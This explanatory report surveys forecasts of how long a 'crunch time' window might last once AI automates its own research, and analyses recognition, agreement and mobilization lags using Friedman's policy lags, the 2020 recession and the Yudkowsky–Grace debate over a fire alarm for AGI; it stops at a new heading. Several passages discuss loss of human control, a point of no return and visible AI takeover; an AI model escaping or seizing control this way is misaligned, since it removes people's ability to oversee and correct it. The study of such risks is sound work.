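# Recognition and mobilization lag as a share of a short AI safety window

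## The critical period and how long it may last

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to help with the research and engineering for the next version, which researchers call AI R&D automation. Some of them expect that once this automation goes far enough, AI will change within months from something people can still supervise to something nobody can control. The window is the period between when AI begins to speed up its own development dangerously and when people can no longer respond effectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR who forecasts AI progress, and others call it "crunch time".

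The people who could act in that period must first notice it, agree on what it means and mobilize. How much of the window will be gone by then?

The answer depends heavily on how long the window is, and estimates run from days to many years.

### How automated research could compress years into months

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the governance institute GovAI, starts from the fact that only thousands of people do frontier AI research. Once an AI system can do their work, a company can run many copies of it at once, which could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. If these build better successors, the workforce grows again.

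*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which models use it about tenfold. Together, these increase the number of AI workers at a given level of ability about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. While AI does only a small share of the research, its growth barely affects total research effort. In the first year after AI effort equals human effort, the total would grow about thirteenfold.

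More research effort does not guarantee faster progress, though, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) weigh this drag against the growing AI workforce using the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its effort grows in step with its software. Progress then speeds up if the returns are above one and slows down if they are below one. If the returns are two, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the one before, so if the first took three months, any number of doublings would fit into a little over ten months. If the returns are one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

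That arithmetic leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which does not automatically double when the number of researchers does. The main technical disagreement about the length of the window is over how much this limits progress. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an explosion that ran on software alone would also be faster and harder to govern than one that had to wait for new chips and factories.

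People would not speed up along with the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of the century from 1925 to 2025 arriving in a single decade. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They suggest this is equivalent to technology keeping its historical pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Superintelligent advisers might help, but the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could decide.

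### Where the window begins and ends

Cotra set out her account of crunch time in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, which recorded it in October 2025 and released it in February 2026. Her clock starts with an alarm: society learns that AI has fully or almost fully automated R&D at the leading AI company, perhaps at all of them. Progress that people had expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. At the start the AI systems may not be very dangerous. Cotra speaks of having 6, 12 or 18 months from the alarm until "radical superintelligence", and she treats 12 months as a plausible default. (Superintelligence, in the usual definition, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

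The length matters to Cotra because she wants society to use the period to redirect as much AI labor as possible from making better AI to protection: research on keeping AI systems honest and steerable, repair of software flaws before attackers find them, and defenses against engineered diseases. She says this can work only if AI becomes very useful for safety work before it becomes uncontrollable, people can notice the window as they approach it, and the window lasts at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown. She thinks even 12 months is "just not enough time" to get everything in order and hopes for a pause at the brink.

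Even a long enough window could be of little use. Cotra describes an unlucky order of events in which AI systems become excellent at AI research but nothing else. People might then know for six months that crunch time had come but have no AI labor worth redirecting.

The phrase "crunch time" is older than Cotra's account. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts on delaying dangerous AI, used it for the period shortly before companies deploy the critical models, and added that much of what makes this period different depends on whether the actors realize they are near the end. Cotra's version depends instead on a change in how research is done, which is an improvement because that change could go a long way inside a company before the company deployed anything.

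The end of the window is less clear. Paul Christiano, a former head of the US AI Safety Institute, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several endpoints that forecasters tend to conflate, including the arrival of a particular capability, a visible AI takeover, and the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He expects the ability to change course to decline gradually. The window closes at the point of no return, but most forecasts date superintelligence instead because it is easier to define. If Christiano is right, using that date overestimates the window's length.

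### Three places to start the clock

The critical period could be said to start when AI does most research tasks. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. By that measure, the period had not started by August, though it might soon. But the percentage depends on how the work is divided into tasks, and the tasks left to humans may be the ones that limit the overall pace of research.

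Many forecasters have used coding as a narrower stand-in. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to run that experiment, so forecasters use proxies, such as the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Forecasts based on task length can be very sensitive to assumptions about how it grows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes an earlier forecasting model in which one uncertain parameter, governing whether task length grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

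The acceleration of AI progress can also be measured without counting tasks. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked inside the company. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

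This marker can be recognized only after the new pace has lasted some months, and even then it has no clear date. The faster trend goes back to about October 2025, but METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed at first, so the AI-driven part, which is what matters for the window, began at some unknown point in the following year.

Full automation of AI research comes last and is the least open to dispute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. As recently as February, METR's simple model projected 99 percent automation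 in about 2032.

The choice among these markers can matter more than any forecast. In a timeline assumed only for the arithmetic, AI comes to do most research tasks at the start of 2027, full automation follows at the start of July, and superintelligence arrives at the end of the year. This same timeline gives a window of about 26 months if the count starts with the acceleration of October 2025, 12 months if it starts when AI does most research tasks, and 6 months if it starts at full automation.

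### Estimates of its length

The shortest estimates leave no time for a response. Cotra describes the view that once an AI crosses some threshold of generality, it becomes wildly superintelligent within days or weeks. On that view, she says, people probably "wouldn't even notice" before it was too late. The gradual speed-up at Anthropic does not look like such a jump, but it does not rule one out. Cotra herself raises the possibility that narrow research systems might, after a long and visible lead-up, stumble on a training method that takes off very quickly.

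A larger group of estimates is around one year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or roughly a year and a half. They later revised the 65 percent figure to 75 percent.

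Newer forecasts are shorter still. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also report a toy model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which yields superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), also by Patel, argues that automated research will produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

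The agreement among these figures offers limited reassurance, because most of the November forecasts rely on the same METR report and the forecasters read each other's drafts. Their record is also uneven. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years compared with the group's previous model. In August 2026, even the most aggressive forecast by a member of the group put the chance of the AI-driven speed-up it now infers for November at less than 4 percent. A method that underestimated the pace of progress this badly could also overestimate it.

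The case for a longer window rests largely on limits on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR findings as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it arrives. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labor is nearly useless without extra chips. This is still consistent with the more moderate view that a shortage of compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also prove useful only at larger scales than a fixed stock of chips allows. Davidson writes, "It could still go either way." If progress were capped at five times today's pace, ten years of ordinary progress would take two years, which is still alarming but is four times the six months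 that some people fear.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is even more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 27, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within the next three years, a software feedback loop would be strong enough to deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an interview with Patel the year before, he thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away, so his timeline has shortened too.

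A date of 2040 does not imply a fourteen-year window, because someone could expect little to happen until 2039 and then eight months of frantic change. Erdil's view implies a long window because he gives the feedback loop a low probability. Without that loop, AI improves over many years, at a pace that governments and companies have some hope of following. Many economists go further, according to Cotra. They expect AI, like electricity and computers, not to lift growth in the richest economies above its usual 2 percent, so for them there is no window to measure. Cotra replies that growth has accelerated before, most clearly in the Industrial Revolution, and that AI and robots able to do everything needed to make more AI and robots would remove the human limits behind the 2 percent. History doesn't settle this disagreement, which is over whether AI belongs with electricity and computers or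 with the Industrial Revolution.

### Whether the window has already opened

Some people think the critical period has already begun. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues this in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), citing the METR report and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that the part of the speed-up due to AI, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace, is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) concludes that if companies fail to solve alignment during the explosion, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a severe slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

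In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives the most developed argument, which infers from a modest-sounding doubling what must be happening to the researchers.

Cotra models capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. If compute grows no faster than before and capability advances twice as fast, the algorithmic part must be growing more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so effective labor must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Her final estimate is an uplift of about tenfold, as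 if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold. The close agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the equal weighting of labor and compute is an assumption and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that self-reports have many limitations.

One reason for caution is that when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would inflate the apparent speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence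 in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks they should have shifted their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

The dispute over whether the window has opened is partly about which marker to use. Cotra's October 2025 definition requires full or nearly full automation, so by that definition the window had not opened when Anthropic's AI systems were doing about a quarter of the work, though by measured acceleration it probably had. Agreeing on a threshold has not settled the dispute either. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that runs, or that the company expects to run, at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In the first week of November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A few days later, Cotra read the policy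 alongside METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

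## Noticing, agreeing and mobilizing as separate delays

Noticing, agreeing and mobilizing are three separate delays between the start of the window and a working response, and a different event ends each. Cotra concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but her conclusion did not oblige anyone to respond, and it did not move any researchers or computers to new work.

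The recognition lag runs from the start of the window until a given actor believes that it has started. If an official receives an alarming report in March but does not believe it until June, the lag ends in June. Each actor has its own recognition lag, so there is usually no single date when "society" noticed.

The agreement lag runs from recognition until everyone whose consent is needed has agreed on a response. Agreeing that something is happening is much easier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described a panel in New York at which about seven of ten speakers expected AI able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they retreated to a much milder idea of such an AI. Their apparent agreement could not have supported a common plan.

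Talking does not always close such gaps. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, noted that people who have heard each other's reasons still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Cotra said that people who fear catastrophe expect AI to overturn society within perhaps a year and would like it to take ten, while enthusiasts expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like it to take 35. Wiblin suggested that both groups may want a similar speed but push in opposite directions because they disagree about what will happen if nobody interferes.

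Agreement in principle can also leave the amount of effort undecided. The leading AI companies all plan to turn AI labor toward safety once AI automates their research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, which describes the October 2025 interview, none had committed to redirecting any particular share of that labor. A company in that position would have to argue about the amount during the window.

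The mobilization lag runs from agreement until people, computing power, money and legal authority are at work on the response. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a test for whether a government has responded to the spread of AI-driven robots. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The test has to be stricter in a window of months, because a formal review could run for most of that time without protecting anyone. Mobilization ends when safety researchers are using the computing power or inspectors are on site.

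The response lag is the time from the start of the window to a working response. If noticing, agreeing and mobilizing happen one after another, the response lag is the sum of their three lags. The usable time is what remains of the window after the response lag.

### Friedman's three lags

Economists divided up delays like these long before anyone applied them to AI. *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (Friedman, 1948) split the delay in any corrective action into three parts: from the need for action to recognition of the need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Friedman was asking whether governments should fight recessions with measures chosen case by case or rely on taxes and benefits that adjust automatically. If the total delay was long and unpredictable, a stimulus meant for a recession might arrive after the economy had recovered and make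 the next swing worse.

Automatic adjustment has no recognition lag. When incomes fall, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise, whether or not any official has noticed a recession. Friedman observed that the recognition lag for deliberate measures could even be negative if officials forecast accurately, but he thought forecasters' record ruled that out. An actor who correctly foresaw an AI window could likewise prepare before it opened, but the uneven record of AI forecasters gives little more reason to count on this than Friedman had.

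Friedman argued that the delay between recognition and action depends on the policy tool. A central bank can buy or sell bonds almost at once. A tax change takes longer, even if legislators have chosen the new rates in advance, because someone must still inform taxpayers and collectors, give them time to adjust and circulate new forms. Government spending is slowest, because no amount of planning lets projects start efficiently overnight. Preparation can therefore eliminate the time spent deciding but leave much of the time spent getting started. This is a good reason to treat agreement and mobilization as separate lags, although Friedman combined them.

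Economists later spoke of an inside lag, which lasts until a policy is adopted, and an outside lag, which lasts until the policy takes effect, but they have not all divided the two at the same point. In a comment published with Bach's *Processes and Responses in Monetary Control* (1965), Warren Smith described a study by Brown, Solow, Ando and Kareken in which the inside lag ends when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responds to the need for action. A middle lag then lasts until interest rates and credit terms change, and an outside lag follows until production changes. In *How Feasible Is a Flexible Monetary Policy?* (1987), Cagan and Schwartz start the inside lag only when the Federal Reserve supplies reserves to the banks, and end it when the money stock changes. A textbook from Open Textbooks adds an "implementation lag" that ends when a policy is enacted, so despite its name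 it corresponds to agreement, not mobilization.

The table uses the common meaning, in which the inside lag ends with adoption.

| Delay in the AI case | Starts when | Ends when | Friedman's division | Inside or outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | the window opens | an actor believes it has opened | need to recognition | inside |
| Agreement lag | the actor believes it | those whose consent the response requires settle on it | recognition to action | inside |
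| Mobilization lag | they settle on it | people, computing power, money and authority are at work | recognition to action | outside |
| The safety work itself (not part of the response lag) | the work begins | the work produces results | action to effects | outside |

Unlike a dangerous AI window, recessions recur, so economists could measure their lags repeatedly. *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy* (Hamburger, 1971) quotes Friedman's finding that, across 18 business cycles, growth in the money stock peaked an average of about 16 months before business did, though the gap varied from 6 to 29 months. Even with this much data, the estimates Hamburger surveys range from almost no lag to effects spread over two and a half years. Because the AI window would happen only once, anyone estimating its lags beforehand has to use numbers from other emergencies.

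A central bank also has more power over its problem than any one body has over AI. The Federal Reserve's policy committee meets eight times a year, can confer in between, and can act as soon as it has decided. If it acts too late, it can reverse course in the next cycle, whereas no later correction would be possible after the point of no return in an AI window.

In *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, Okun (1972) answered Friedman by pointing out that the lags that slow a remedy also slow the recession. A fall in investment spreads through the economy from one income to the next, as a tax cut does, which gives officials time to act before the damage builds up. The argument works because the disturbance and the remedy travel through the same channels. AI research that speeds up inside a data center does not have to pass through the households, ministries and legislatures that slow a response. A chip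 shortage might slow the research, but not necessarily for as long as the response takes.

### What the response lag leaves out

The response lag ends when safety work starts, but the work itself may take a long time. In the study by Brown and colleagues, only about 17 percent of the effect of a change in machinery orders showed up in production within three months, and about half within a year. A central bank that reacted instantly to a downturn would still have waited for most of the benefit. Similarly, a company could assign all its AI labor to safety on the first day of the window and still need months to learn whether its systems were honest. Faster recognition would not help that company, which would need better research methods or a longer window.

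Friedman suspected, without much evidence, that the measures governments can take fastest are also the slowest to work. Bond purchases can be made quickly but take a long time to affect jobs, while public spending is slow to start but then employs people almost immediately. Responses to AI may face a similar trade-off. Halting a training run would take effect at once, but getting everyone to consent could take months. A new research program would be easier to agree on but slower to help. The response lag doesn't include the time a measure takes to work, so comparing the two by that lag alone would make the research program look better than it is.

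The general slowness of law is a separate issue. Liu describes the "pacing problem", the growing gap between fast technological change and slower legal and institutional adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) tracks how long US measures that deal with AI took to go from proposal to enactment. Its examples include gaps of 664 and 445 days, compared with fewer than 100 days between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

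These figures are poor estimates of the agreement lag in an emergency. They are measured from the day someone proposes a bill, which could be long before or long after a danger appears. The 664-day example is a section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting act, with AI as one possible research topic, and the 445-day example concerns AI training for government purchasing staff. Nobody had much reason to hurry either one. They show how long Congress can take over routine business, and it has sometimes moved far faster.

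### Several actors at once

Company staff, executives, governments and the public will notice the window at different times, and they need different amounts of time to decide and to act. Some of these delays can run in parallel. The total delay depends on which actors the response needs and which of them must wait for others.

Suppose the response is to stop training more powerful models while existing AI systems work on safety. One company's safety staff must prepare the research projects, its executives must release the computing power, and the government must order rival companies to stop training them too. The figures below are invented.

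| Actor | Recognition | Agreement | Mobilization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Executives | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Government | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 24 weeks |

If each actor notices the danger independently and none waits for another, the full response is in place after 24 weeks, when the government, the slowest actor, is ready. Adding the three totals would give 46 weeks and greatly overstate the delay. Halving the staff's 10 weeks would save no time, but cutting the government's recognition lag from 10 weeks to 4 would save 6 weeks.

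Now suppose the government learns nothing until the executives tell it in week 8, after settling their own position. Officials take another 6 weeks to examine the evidence and become convinced. The government then recognizes the danger in week 14, agrees in week 22 and has the order in force in week 28. Every week the executives spend deciding now delays the whole response by a week, even though their own preparations finish long before the government's. The slowest necessary actor still sets the total delay, but part of that delay is time it spends waiting for another actor.

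One actor's lags can overlap too. If officials draft the order and recruit inspectors while ministers are still arguing, they might finish four of the six weeks of preparation before the decision. The mobilization lag would shrink to two weeks and the total to 24 weeks. But the preparations could be wasted if the ministers settle on something else. Liu makes the related point that the three lags in the governance of robots often come in sequence but don't have to.

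The choice of response also determines who needs to take part. If the company were willing to halt alone while its rivals carried on, it could do so in 12 weeks, because it would not need the government. The table has no row for the public, but if legislators refuse to act without voters' support, the time the public takes to notice becomes part of the government's agreement lag.

A short lag can also hide a gap in coverage. Liu notes that authorities may respond quickly to the deployments they can see while missing most of the others. For example, a government might react within days to reports from one AI company but have no meaningful response lag to measure for a competitor that reported nothing.

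### The recession that ended before its official start

The US recession of early 2020 is a useful test of these definitions, because the committee that officially dates recessions announced this one more than five weeks after it had ended. The committee is a group of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. In its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020), it determined that economic activity had peaked in February. More than a year later, in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021), it placed the low point in April 2020. By the committee's convention, a recession begins in the month after the peak, so this one lasted two months, March and April, and was the shortest on record.

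Congress acted before the committee's announcement. The Senate passed the CARES Act, a relief package of nearly $2 trillion, on March 25, and the House passed it on March 27 (Greenberg Traurig, 2020). The president signed it the same day (White House, 2020), 73 days before the announcement. It was the third aid package to become law that month, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2020).

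Congress could move this quickly because nobody had to infer the cause from economic statistics. The pandemic hit the economy with full force in March, as the blog Conversable Economist (2020) noted. The NBER committee cited the unprecedented numbers of new unemployment insurance claims filed in the second half of that month. In June the economist Jeffrey Frankel wrote, "We all knew about the recession already."

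The committee had a long recognition lag because it keeps a historical record, and before adding a recession it weighs how deep the decline was, how long it lasted and how widely it spread. Congress did not need the committee's consent, so this lag was not part of the response lag. If the law had made relief conditional on an official finding of recession, all three months would have counted toward the response lag.

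The signing of the CARES Act ended the agreement lag for that package but not the mobilization lag. Officials still had to get the money to households, small businesses and hospitals.

The committee was unusually fast in 2020. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists six announcements of a peak since 1980. Measured from the end of the peak month, the delays range from just over three months in 2020 to eleven months for the December 2007 peak. The committee also announced the July 1990 peak after the recession had ended, and it announced the March 2001 peak in that recession's final month.

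A gradual speed-up of AI research may be more like those earlier recessions, which the committee had to identify from months of data, than like the one in 2020. METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic about a year after the faster trend seems to have begun. A six-month window could open and close in that time. In 2020 Congress could act without the official finding because it could already see an epidemic and a surge in unemployment claims. Legislators waiting for proof that AI research had become dangerously fast might have no such obvious evidence.

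## Why no clear alarm may announce dangerous AI

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that there will be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and a fire alarm would be an event that makes everyone realize the time to act has come. Many people expect such an event, one as obvious as the pandemic was in March 2020.

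If he was right, those who notice the window early will have trouble persuading the rest.

### The smoke experiment

The argument starts from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, white smoke began to come through a wall vent and gradually filled the room. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror to see who would report it. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, none of whom knew the smoke was staged, and some sat with two actors told to appear unconcerned.

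| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75 percent |
| Three students | 38 percent (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 percent |

Students who were alone failed to report the smoke a quarter of the time. If students in groups of three had behaved the same way, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. In the other five, the students stayed where they were even when the smoke made them cough. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide.

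### Why AI might produce smoke but no alarm

Yudkowsky blames the students' inaction on embarrassment. A student who sees the smoke does not want to be seen panicking over nothing, so he keeps a calm face and glances at the others. They are doing the same, and everyone mistakes the others' composure for a judgment that the room is safe, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

People who hesitate like this usually tell themselves that they are unsure about the danger. Yudkowsky thinks they are mistaken about their own motives, and he cites fire alarms as evidence. Most alarms are false, so smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is. Yet people who would stay seated when they see the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He argues that the alarm creates common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for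 leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that there will be many signs that AGI is approaching but no clear alarm, because people can dispute any sign short of AGI itself. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, observers learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than it looked. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov mostly showed that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's victories at Go revealed more about AI, but he could not prove it, and nobody could work out from them how many years remained before AGI.

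Leading researchers have said they would be convinced AGI was near if they could see how to build it with their existing tools, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if an AI's intelligence in conversation deeply impressed them. By the time researchers can see how to build AGI, there will be little time left to warn anyone. Their work will never feel easy, because companies pay them to work on whatever is still hard. Today's chatbots arguably meet the third condition, yet experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

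Yudkowsky also gave historical examples. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a breakthrough could not see it coming, outsiders had little chance. Two mistakes do not establish how often experts get such dates wrong, but Yudkowsky's narrower point is that experts said "fifty years" whether the technology was fifty years away or two, so a listener could learn little from hearing it.

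He had tested this informally at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a new method reached about 70 percent. The panelist's prediction held, but Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence about the coming decades did not rest on any model of how the field would progress.

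He offered a way for people to check their own motives. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within a given number of years at 50 percent, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do about them. If acting now would then feel easy, uncertainty was not what had been stopping them.

Yudkowsky expected it to remain embarrassing to call AGI close until very near the end. That now looks wrong, because by late 2026 forecasters openly publish dates for AGI in 2027. He was more accurate in predicting that prominent experts would keep disputing what the signs meant even after they became blatant. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, did not settle whether crunch time had begun.

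### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects its account of fire alarms. She has no firm view on whether AI will produce one, but argues that people rarely escape danger by responding to such alarms, even in fires.

People often don't act even when a literal alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke detector rang as well, and the results looked much the same. The person alone jumped up to investigate, while those surrounded by actors stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard only an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many grew visibly nervous. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert whom Grace quotes says that diners who had paid for their meals could see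 the smoke and hear the alarm but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace says she does not know how well supported this explanation is.

These are anecdotes, but they are a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation because an alarm that works only some of the time has trouble creating common knowledge. Someone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms cannot infer from hearing one that everyone now considers it respectable to leave.

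Grace thinks that when fire alarms work, they do so for several more ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, warn people too far away to see the smoke, and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, anyone who stays inside will get into trouble. An alarm also gives worried people something to cite besides their own fear. Such evidence can reduce embarrassment gradually, without a single moment when everyone stops feeling it. Grace found in a survey that the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. An official who cites that figure sounds less excitable than one who says that AI seems frightening. Officials can use METR's figure for the acceleration at Anthropic in the same way.

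Instead of the alarm, Grace describes a gradual escalation. One person asks in a mildly curious tone whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and thinks it might be smoke. Somebody goes to look and reports back, and the group becomes more worried or less. Once one person has walked out, the next finds it easier to leave, because the first has already risked looking silly. In a study of behavior in fires, Canter similarly notes that people at home often rely on one another for information and check what they hear.

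Grace finds the same pattern in larger dangers. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong scientific support for the theory that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned the gases. But the academy was investigating because a smaller group had been worried for some time. Concern about recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) began with a few scientists and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them to the end. Grace knows of no single event in either case that made it clear to everyone that it was time to act.

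She also doubts that the smoke experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that groups and individuals behave differently, but not which of them was mistaken. Three people who each find the smoke doubtful have more evidence than one person who does, and they may be right to stay calmer. There was also no fire, so to conclude that the groups underreacted, one has to assume that the deception fully convinced them. People on their own may overreact to many harmless things, and being with others may correct this. Outside the laboratory, crowds sometimes panic, which would be odd if company always suppressed fear.

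Embarrassment about fear may not be why the students stayed put. They told the experimenters afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog rather than a sign of fire, and two suspected a gas meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, although nobody could see how they reacted. Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke, with the first person to see it typically taking twenty seconds, compared with under five for students on their own. Grace suspects a more general reluctance to stand out, the kind that stops people from correcting a professor's equation or being the first to dance. She still guesses that people feel somewhat more pressure not to show fear than not to show calm.

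Grace's last point is that people build fire alarms rather than find them in nature. Engineers chose how much smoke should set off the bell, and institutions taught everyone to leave when it rings. Yudkowsky was looking for a development in AI clear enough to serve as an alarm by itself, but any such development will worry some people and not others. A change in the social situation is a better candidate. Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because somebody else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. One reason AI may have no alarm is that nobody has built one. She adds that cautious rules are easier to write long before an emergency, when writing them doesn't make anyone look frightened.

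Grace's account leaves much of Yudkowsky's argument intact. She doesn't identify a clear signal that everyone will accept, and she agrees that people in groups discount risks more than they should. But while Yudkowsky expects people waiting for a signal to wait until the end, Grace expects concern to keep rising without one, more slowly than it should but still substantially. Her examples fit this pattern better than his example does, since societies have often acted on ambiguous evidence.

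A slow response may be good enough for a danger that takes decades to develop, as the thinning of the ozone layer did. If the window is only a year, a slow response could end the same way as no response. Grace acknowledges in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late.

### What makes an event a warning shot

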